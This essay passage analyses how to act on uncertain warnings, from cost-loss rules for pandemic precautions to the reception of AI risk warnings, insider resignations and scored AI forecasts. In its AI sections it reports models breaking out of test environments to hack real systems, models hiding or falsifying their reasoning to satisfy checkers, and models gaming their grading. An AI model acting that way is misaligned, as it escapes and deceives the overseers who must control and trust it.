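|---|---|---|---|---|---|
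| Set up testing | $10 million | $1 billion | $30 million | Yes | 1% |
| Stockpile masks | $3 million | $200 million | $6 million | Yes | 1.5% |
| Cancel large events for a month | $60 million | $1 billion | $30 million | No | 6% |
| Close schools and workplaces for a month | $1.5 billion | $5 billion | $150 million | No | 30% |

A chance of only 3% is a good reason to keep the schools open, but not to go without masks. The savings in the table partly overlap, so a city that already has good testing would gain less from cancelling events than the table suggests.

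The rule also assumes that only the average result matters. A city that could not recover from a $10 billion loss might sensibly pay more than the rule allows, just as homeowners buy fire insurance even though insurers expect to profit from it.

### When waiting helps

Nobody has to decide everything on the first day. Suppose the city can wait two weeks and will then know for certain whether the epidemic is coming. If it waits, it pays for a precaution only if it needs it, but the precaution may prevent less harm by then. Call that smaller amount *M*. Acting today gains *pL* − *C* on average, and waiting gains *p*(*M* − *C*). Acting today is better when

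*p*(*L* − *M*) > (1 − *p*)*C*

The left side is the expected harm from delay. The right side is the money the city can expect to save by waiting, because it will probably find that it doesn't need the precaution.

For the masks, the right side is 0.97 × $3 million, or $2.9 million. If masks will sell out within two weeks, *M* is zero and the expected harm from delay is $6 million, so the city should buy today. If shops will still have plenty at the same price, delay does no harm and the city should wait. In January 2020, Rick Bright argued that masks were about to run out.

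Closing schools and workplaces is different, because at 3% the city can expect to lose $1.35 billion by closing them today. If closing them in two weeks would still prevent $3 billion of harm, waiting is clearly better. But cases can grow quickly, and in March 2020 WHO reported a 13-fold rise in two weeks. Once so many people have caught the virus that a closure would prevent only $1 billion of harm, it is no longer worth the $1.5 billion it costs, and a city that insists on certainty may not get it before then.

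Officials also learn from waiting only if somebody is gathering information. While the United States tested only travellers and their contacts, officials learned very little about whether the virus was spreading at home. Testing is therefore worth more than the table shows, because it also makes delaying the expensive measures safer.

Officials can often split a precaution into a part that must start early and a part that can wait. Albert Sabin's 1976 plan to store the swine flu vaccine did this.

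### Was the failure one of prediction?

In April 2020 Scott Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex that the press and the experts should be blamed for hearing that a catastrophe was unlikely and acting as if it were impossible, rather than for failing to predict the pandemic. Investors and the superforecasters, whose 3% forecast he cited, had also failed to predict it, and he concluded that doing so in mid-February was very hard.

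He illustrated the difference with a survey of an online forum about probabilistic reasoning. Many of its regular users had paid to have their brains frozen after death, in the hope that future doctors could revive them. They put the chance of success at about 12%, while a comparison group with no interest in the procedure put it at 15%. The two groups roughly agreed on the odds, but only the first thought a small chance of a very large benefit was worth paying for.

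Alexander wanted to ask any journalist who had reassured readers what probability the experts had given. If it was 10%, he thought the headline should have reported a 10% chance of a pandemic that would wreck the economy and kill hundreds of thousands of people. He suspected that many people had not let themselves consider the idea until somebody proved it.

The people he cited as having done well had not confidently predicted the pandemic either. Kelsey Piper noted in her article of 6 February that overwhelmed hospitals in Wuhan could test only their sickest patients. She wrote that deaths could climb into the tens of thousands if countries failed to control the virus. She thought a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but "still in play", and soon afterwards she urged readers to buy food and essential supplies. Her article was wrong as a forecast, but anyone who followed her advice was better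 prepared than most people.

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist and journalist, wrote in February 2020 that people had a civic duty to prepare. She had given a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, writing that global institutions were failing and that few people understood exponential growth. There she quoted the CDC's projection of a million cases, which proved far too high. Alexander doesn't count this against her. He thinks she was right both times to say that the outbreak might become a disaster and that people should therefore prepare.

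Some of the record from February 2020 fits his argument well. Fauci already expected a pandemic at the start of the month, and British ministers had a worst-case scenario. A better forecast would not have helped people who were ignoring the forecasts they already had.

But prediction mattered more than Alexander allows. In the invented city, a 3% chance is enough to justify testing and masks, 10% also justifies cancelling large events, and closing schools requires more than 30%. If forecasters say 3% when the evidence supports 10 or 15%, as the superforecasters may have done on 20 February, officials who follow the rule will still do too little. Alexander writes that an honest article in February would have told readers to "definitely stop large gatherings". Whether that advice was justified depends on how much disruption stopping them causes and how many infections it prevents, not only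 on the uncertainty.

Alexander also offers no evidence that the people he praises held the same probabilities as everyone else and merely acted on them better. They may have been more worried. He chose them after the pandemic had begun. His record of Tufekci's warnings is less selective than most, because it includes one that no disaster followed, but it covers only two warnings.

### Does the rule justify endless alarms?

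One objection is that there is always some disaster with a 3% chance of happening. A government that took every one seriously would spend a lot of time and money on disasters, most of which would never happen.

Acting on a warning can be worth the cost even if most warnings are false alarms. Suppose the invented city buys masks for 100 separate threats, each with a 3% chance of becoming an epidemic. It spends $300 million, and about 97 of the threats come to nothing. The other three become epidemics, in which the masks prevent $600 million of harm. In practice the city would not have to buy masks 100 times, since unused ones stay good for some years.

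This calculation depends on the 3% estimate being accurate, however. If the true chance is 1%, the same policy costs $300 million and prevents $200 million in losses. People who care deeply about a danger can easily overestimate its likelihood threefold, and nobody could detect that error from a single threat. The best protection is a long record of scored forecasts, but few people who give warnings have one.

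The objection is strongest against warnings about enormous losses. Anyone can say there is a one in a million chance of losing $100 trillion. The expected loss is then $100 million, so the rule appears to justify spending up to that much on precautions. If the listener doubts the probability, the speaker can imagine a bigger loss. But nobody can estimate a probability of one in a million from a story, and countless other stories have as little evidence behind them, including ones in which the precaution itself does the damage. The rule shouldn't be applied until the probability is supported by evidence that would look different if the danger were not real. For Covid-19, there was plenty of such evidence by late January, such as the number of infected travellers detected abroad.

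Alarms also use up attention and perhaps trust. The rule can include this as an extra cost. If each false alarm does damage *T* to people's willingness to heed the next one, a public warning is worthwhile when

*pL* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*T*

In the mask example, *pL* is $6 million and *C* is $3 million. If *T* is $2 million, the right side comes to $4.9 million and the city should order the masks. If *T* is $4 million, it should not, because the right side rises to $6.9 million. Nobody knows the value of *T* for epidemics, since researchers disagree about whether even tornado false alarms affect behaviour. But *T* is mainly a reason to be careful about public alarms, because a health department can order masks without announcing anything.

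### Being wrong alone

The cost-loss rule compares costs and losses for a whole city or country, but the person who has to speak up also has a career to think about. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, models why a sensible person might ignore her own evidence and repeat what others have said. The model was meant for investment managers, but it applies in the same way to experts who give warnings.

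Nobody knows which experts are able, including the experts themselves. Able experts tend to notice the same true things, so they usually agree with one another, while the others make unrelated guesses. An employer therefore takes agreement between two experts as a sign that both may be able. This holds even if they turn out to be wrong, because the evidence might have misled any able person.

Invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of all experts are able, and that able experts always see the same evidence and are right 80% of the time, while the rest are right half the time. Danger and safety are equally likely. Anna speaks first and Beth second. Once everyone knows what happened, an employer who believes that both of them spoke honestly will work out these chances that Beth is able:

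| | Beth agreed with Anna | Beth disagreed with Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Beth was right | 65% | 53% |
| Beth was wrong | 46% | 13% |

Being wrong alone is by far the worst result for Beth. Being right alone is also worse for her than being right along with others, because a disagreement means at least one of them was guessing.

Now suppose Anna has said there is no danger, but Beth's evidence points to danger. The two are equally likely to be able, so Beth puts the chance of danger at 50%. If she warns of danger, her reputation will be 53% or 13% with equal chance, which averages 33%. If she agrees with Anna, it averages 55%. Even if the employer realises that she would have agreed whatever she saw, and so learns nothing about her, her reputation stays at 50%. She therefore agrees, and the public hears the same view from two experts without learning that Beth's evidence pointed to danger.

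Even with stronger evidence, Beth would keep quiet until she was about 88% sure if she expected the employer to judge her by the same table. Under the cost-loss rule, the invented city should already have been buying masks at a 1.5% probability.

The result depends on the assumption that able people make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, observers could learn nothing about Beth's ability from her agreement with Anna, and Beth would have no reason to copy her. The model also leaves out conscience and curiosity. People whose job is to comment on outbreaks may also earn more respect by being early. Helen Branswell and Caitlin Rivers warned in January and apparently were not penalized for it.

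Still, some of what people did in 2020 looks like this. Chris Whitty was reluctant to let Britain be the first country to give up on containment, and Piper and her scientific sources copied each other's cautious tone. It is hard to prove that they did so out of fear for their reputations, because people also follow a consensus when they think it is right, and the economists in Denrell and Fang's study did well by following one. Herding can also spread alarm, since Beth would have agreed with Anna even if Anna had said there was danger.

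Beth's position is so difficult partly because she can only say "danger" or "no danger". If she could say that there is a 15% chance of disaster, and that this is enough to justify buying masks, she wouldn't be proved wrong if the disaster didn't happen. But this only protects her if her employer understands probabilities.

### When a warning works

The CDC's Ebola projection described what would happen without further intervention or changes in people's behaviour. Foreign governments then sent money and medical staff, West Africans changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and the epidemic stopped growing long before it reached a million cases. Tufekci's warning can look like a mistake as a result, but Alexander suggests that the epidemic may have stopped growing because people like her raised the alarm.

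He may be right, but anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say the same. To tell a warning that worked from one that was mistaken, it helps to check whether anyone had acted before the danger receded. The swine flu virus of 1976 had disappeared from Fort Dix months before the first vaccinations in October, so the vaccination campaign can't have stopped it. In West Africa, the epidemic slowed while a large response was under way. This is better evidence for the warnings, although it doesn't show how much of the slowdown the foreign aid caused, let alone any newspaper article.

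Comparing places that acted with places that didn't is better still. If every country had responded as Taiwan did and had as few deaths, many people would probably remember the virus as another scare like bird flu. They don't, because they can see what happened in Britain and Italy. When a danger threatens the whole world at once and everyone takes the same precautions, this comparison is impossible.

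This makes preventing disasters an unrewarding job. Officials may look hysterical for acting on a warning and preventing the disaster, and will look sensible if they ignore it and get lucky. Records of false alarms will also count unfairly against the people whose warnings did the most good, unless somebody checks what happened after each warning.

### Where to set the threshold

Even someone with no reputation to protect has to decide how likely a disaster must be before she acts. LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting game illustrates this decision. It froze on 18 of the game's 60 nights. The table gives the result for a manager who always followed the advice, assuming each salting costs $1,000 and each frost on unsalted roads costs $5,000.

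| Adviser recommends salt when the chance of frost reaches | Frosts caught, out of 18 | Needless saltings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 38 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 16 | 29 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 12 | 18 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 7 | 8 | $70,000 |

The cheapest policy, the 20% cut-off, produces 29 false alarms and still misses two frosts. Catching those two with the 10% cut-off means salting on eleven more nights, nine of them unnecessarily, and costs slightly more than it saves. If a missed frost cost $50,000, the total for the 10% cut-off would still be $56,000, but the total for the 20% cut-off would be $145,000. For disasters far worse than a frozen road, the right threshold is low, and most of the alarms will be false.

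The students had it easier than ministers because their probabilities came from weather records. A minister has to judge how likely a warning is to be true from the evidence and the person giving it. Lowering the threshold means listening to people who seem unreliable, and most of them will be unreliable. A mistake about an important detail doesn't reliably identify the cranks, since Li Wenliang made one when he called the new virus SARS.

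Suppose a health department receives 1,000 warnings, ten of which are true. A strict official acts on 25 warnings, five of them true. A lenient official acts on 300, nine of them true. If acting on a warning means buying $3 million of masks, the lenient official spends $825 million more and prevents an extra $800 million of harm, a net loss of $25 million. But she could first spend $50,000 checking each of the 275 extra warnings, which would cost about $14 million in total. If the checks rejected none of the true warnings, they would need to reject only 13 of the 271 false ones for her to do better than the strict official. Helen Chu's swabs were a check of this kind.

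Better evidence can reduce both missed events and false alarms, while moving the threshold for warning reduces one but increases the other. Black and Ashley report that after the National Weather Service installed new radar, it gave warnings for 60% of tornadoes, up from 35%, and expected deaths per tornado were 45% lower. Forecasters later put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. According to Lim and colleagues, the share of warnings that are false alarms has fallen since 2012, but so has the share of tornadoes that forecasters warn about.

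## AI warnings and how they were received

The best-known false alarm about AI came in February 2019, when OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, withheld the full version of a program called GPT-2. The program could continue almost any passage of English, and OpenAI feared that people might misuse it. That harm did not come, and critics have accused AI companies of raising false alarms ever since. By the autumn of 2026, though, some of the people giving warnings had quit jobs at those companies to do so, and most Americans told pollsters they were worried too.

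### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

OpenAI said it was afraid that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam. It could show fluent samples of the model's text but no case of misuse. It released a version about a twelfth of the full size for other researchers to study. News outlets soon ran headlines calling GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear.

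OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full one on 5 November 2019, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" so far. Two computer science graduates had already built their own copy with about $50,000 of computing. No flood of fake news followed even after anyone could download the full version, so the threat from GPT-2 was small, and the nine-month delay can't be what prevented a flood.

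OpenAI's decision to delay the release may still have been reasonable. Outside researchers lost some months of work, but nobody in February 2019 had seen what the public would do with such a program. OpenAI disowned the decision in 2025, describing it as an example of treating AI systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the passage and warns against concluding that OpenAI was silly without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, asked what evidence showed that the caution was excessive given what people knew at the time. According to Fortune (2025), he thought OpenAI was moving towards releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

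The original worry was also premature but not foolish. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its newer models, although none had reached many people.

Former OpenAI staff, including two who had helped announce GPT-2, founded a rival company, Anthropic, in 2021. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to one of its own models, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking computers than earlier models.

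| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2019 | April 2026 |
| Feared harm | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Attacks on computer systems |
| Who could use it at first | Everyone, in a much smaller version | Selected organisations, to secure their own software |
| Wider release | The full model, after nine months | A model of the same class with added safeguards, after two months |
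| What followed | Little misuse | Outside reviewers confirmed part of the claim |

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) checked Anthropic's claim against the public evidence. It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to write attacks that use software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding those flaws in practice. So Anthropic was partly right. If the trend held, its rivals would catch up in about seven months, giving the chosen organisations roughly that long to repair their software.

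Anyone who dismissed Mythos because of GPT-2 was reasoning like the people who expected the new coronavirus to be another SARS. The GPT-2 case was a fair reason for initial doubt, but it wasn't evidence of Mythos's capabilities, which outsiders could examine.

Within months there was better evidence, of a kind nobody could have cited in 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). In OpenAI's case, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their tests.

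### The statements of 2023

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading laboratory stopped, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google that May so that he could speak freely. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 20%. At the end of the month, Hinton, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks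 of pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement showed that the danger was not a fringe concern. It left out how likely extinction was, when it might happen and what anyone should do. The same gaps weakened warnings about a pandemic before 2020. Governments responded, at least for a while. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November, and President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

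People gave up very little to sign the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. Geoffrey Hinton had left his job at Google, but he was 75, and the chief executives who signed kept building the technology they had warned about.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

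That same week Kelsey Piper, who in February 2020 had urged Vox's readers to prepare for Covid-19, revealed why so few former employees said such things. OpenAI had been asking people who left to promise in writing never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April, refused to sign, though he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. The company then dropped the clause and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares.

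So the clause probably cost nobody any money, but it could still have kept people quiet. Nobody knows how many warnings it suppressed, just as nobody knows how many people were too embarrassed to speak up about Covid in February 2020.

In June, Kokotajlo and other insiders published a letter demanding a "right to warn". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a New York Times report that the group included nine current and former OpenAI employees. The signatories asked companies to give up such agreements, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They pointed out that ordinary laws protect people who report crimes, but much of what worried them was legal. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed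 that rigorous debate was crucial.

Two months later, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not comment. In September 2025, California passed a law that protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks.

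### The resignations of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than any human and can keep improving itself. He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press admitted their fear in private.

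Coxon's post mainly reported what his colleagues thought. He did not reveal an accident or a broken rule, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what competition would make the company do later. His warning is therefore harder to check than Ai Fen's photograph of a laboratory report.

But several colleagues confirmed his main claim under their own names. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

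In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains why someone with such fears might stay. Joe Benton had left Anthropic in late August and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI systems. He writes that many safety researchers feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their places. Coxon described the same mood to Time magazine as a kind of resignation.

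Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about Coxon. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

In early October David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned too. He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His complaint was more specific than Coxon's, in that he thought OpenAI's habit of rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error", which is a poor method when one error could be catastrophic. He wanted laboratories to be as rigorous as nuclear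 power plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, published an open letter on the news site Transformer asking safety-minded researchers to leave the leading companies (Bengio, 2026). He had already told the United Nations Security Council that companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). In the letter, he admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any serious danger was remote and that others would fix it in time.

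If the most careful people follow Bengio's advice and leave, the companies may become less careful, and outsiders will lose colleagues who can tell them what is happening inside. Bengio acknowledges that staff have information and resources the public lacks, but thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough to justify staying.

In November Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, said in a Toronto lecture that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In 2023 he had put the overall chance of a takeover at 22%. "High" could mean 22% or much more, so his new warning can't be scored as a forecast.

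*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Her sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people checking.

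The article can't show how common these views are, because its sources are anonymous and the two companies employ thousands of people. But part of the technical claim has independent support. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests models, found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

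Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said its employees were wrong to worry. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

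### Does alarm advertise the product?

The most common reason for distrusting these warnings is that they make AI sound powerful, which helps companies sell it. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, made this argument in Fortune a month after Coxon resigned. He writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that companies seeking enormous sums from investors need to be selling something enormously powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. The White House has also dismissed Anthropic's warnings as a business ploy, according to Talking Points Memo's *Inside a Perfect Storm* (2026).

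If this explained the warnings, people should mostly give them when they stand to gain. Some did gain, but others lost a good deal.

| Who warned | What they stood to gain | What they lost or risked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaders | Customers and investors who want a careful company; it went public in autumn 2026 | Sales of models that it delayed or restricted |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted very powerful AI by 2027 | An investment fund with over $1.5 billion by 2025 | His job at OpenAI, which accused him of leaking |
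| Kokotajlo | A public reputation | Shares worth most of his family's wealth, had OpenAI taken them |
| Coxon | Fame; he still owns OpenAI shares | His job and his Anthropic shares |
| Robinson | A wider audience | His job |
| Bengio | Recruits for his own non-profit laboratory | Credit for part of his life's work, which he now regrets |

The objection is hardest to apply to Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He would gain if OpenAI's value rose, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to raise it.

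Bengio has more of a personal interest than he may appear to. His letter asks people to quit their jobs, invites them to work on safer AI, and mentions that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to his laboratory. But the laboratory has no shareholders, and he had been giving the same warning for years before he founded it.

Losing money shows that someone is sincere, but a sincere person can still be wrong. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who was appalled by the Anthropic employees' posts, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, perhaps sincerely, that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

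None of this refutes Serazio's own argument, because he doesn't claim that anyone is lying. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it, and he accepts that the risks may be real. It is uncertain whether the warnings do help sales. Investors may like to hear that a product is immensely powerful, but they are less likely to enjoy hearing that its makers don't know how to control it or can't release their best version. The warnings also haven't made the public fond of AI.

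Someone with a motive to exaggerate can still be right. Michael Bowen, whose Texas company made masks, was one of the people who told Rick Bright in January 2020 that a mask shortage was coming. Bowen stood to profit from a large government order, but the shortage was real.

Some invented numbers show how far the objection reaches. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a grave danger. She also thinks that a company would sound the alarm 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not, because alarm is good for business. When the company does sound the alarm, her estimate should rise to

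(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 11%

She is right to pay almost no attention to the company, but she should still think the chance is about 10%. Many people who make the sales-pitch objection talk as though it reduced the chance to zero. The objection also doesn't apply to evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the public believes

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys. In one, a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

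In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, long before Coxon resigned, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. The two polls asked different questions, so they don't establish a trend.

People can easily say they are concerned, as they did in January 2020, but this doesn't show what they would give up to reduce the danger. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes in November's congressional elections, apart from some local races and ballot measures. Candidates who raised AI talked mostly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

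Some critics complained in 2023 that talk of extinction would distract people from harms AI was already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which remained the greater worry. The experiments measured opinions just after people read a few headlines. They can't show whether the worry lasts, or whether an employee who resigns persuades more people than a chief executive does.

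Coxon's post offers a rough natural experiment, because others had said much the same before him. These are the view counts that Lichtenberg gives:

| Date | Who resigned | Views |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Leike, head of alignment at OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, of Anthropic's safeguards team | About 1 million in two days |
| September 2026 | Coxon | More than 100 million |

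Leike was far more senior than Coxon, so rank doesn't explain the difference. Lichtenberg suggests that people had become angry about AI for other reasons, above all the data centres being built near their homes. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 77% of respondents were worried about higher electricity bills. The summer's hacking incidents must have mattered too, since they made the idea of AI escaping control much less hypothetical. Luck may explain some of the rest. An essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer comparing AI with the start of the pandemic reached tens of millions of people in February, the same month that Sharma's post reached so few.

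Lichtenberg also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describe how a claim can seem more plausible just because people keep repeating it. They call this an availability cascade, and it works equally well for true and false claims. So 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon is right, just as the calm of people sitting in a room filling with smoke was not evidence that they were safe.

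### Disbelief or inaction

In the two days after Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" the technology. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

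By late 2026 many of the people with the most power over AI said they believed the warnings, but they mostly carried on. Bengio, who heard Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, give speeches to the Security Council very like his own, thinks their actions are "not the actions of leaders who truly believe they have a choice". Benton gives a kinder explanation, which is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together could be breaking competition law. He believes that engineers could build the tools for limiting the pace, but that political will and legal cover are missing.

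Congress could supply the legal cover. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) described three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
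| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

These bills would have seemed extreme a few years earlier, and they are hard to explain if most legislators thought the danger was imaginary. Inaction now looks like a larger obstacle than disbelief, but disbelief still matters at the White House. The Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and any bill they pass will need the signature of President Trump, whose officials called Anthropic's warnings a ploy. Trump met AI executives at the White House in late September, but it is not known whether they changed his mind.

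Someone who believes that AI *could* kill everyone may think the chance is 1% or 50%, and the right response depends partly on which. By the cost-loss rule, even 1% would justify cheap measures such as placing evaluators inside companies and requiring the companies to report accidents. Like testing in February 2020, these measures would also show whether the government needs to do something more expensive. Benton doubts there will be political will for stronger limits while nobody outside the companies can see what their best models do.

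Passing a law would not end the delay either. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the act became law on the new Congress's first day, those measures would start in July 2028, more than halfway through the three years that Christiano was worried about.

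## AI forecasts, scored

How long legislators have to act depends on how fast AI improves, and several groups have published forecasts of its progress that we can now check. Most were too low, as most pandemic forecasts were in early 2020. Nearly all the AI forecasts concern what AI can do. Nobody can score the predictions of catastrophe yet, because their dates have not arrived.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

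In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that AI might well match human abilities by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. In October 2026 he scored his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

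| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
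| AI solves a maths problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. He expected models to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but they got close to that more than three years early.

The largest miss was in mathematics. The 2054 estimate is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Less than two years later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

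He gives two reasons for his other misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued. He also thought about test scores in points when he should have thought in doublings. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that has gained only two points may be about to gain ten. People made the same mistake about case counts in February 2020, although a test score has to level off before 100%.

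Todd's list overstates the evidence because one surprise, the faster pace since 2024, can explain most of its misses. He also mostly compares central estimates with results and doesn't grade probabilities with a scoring rule. And some forecasts were close to the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The survey's forecast was more accurate than Todd's, which was 32% for a date a year later. The same forecasters were about right on a test of AI research engineering and 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking.

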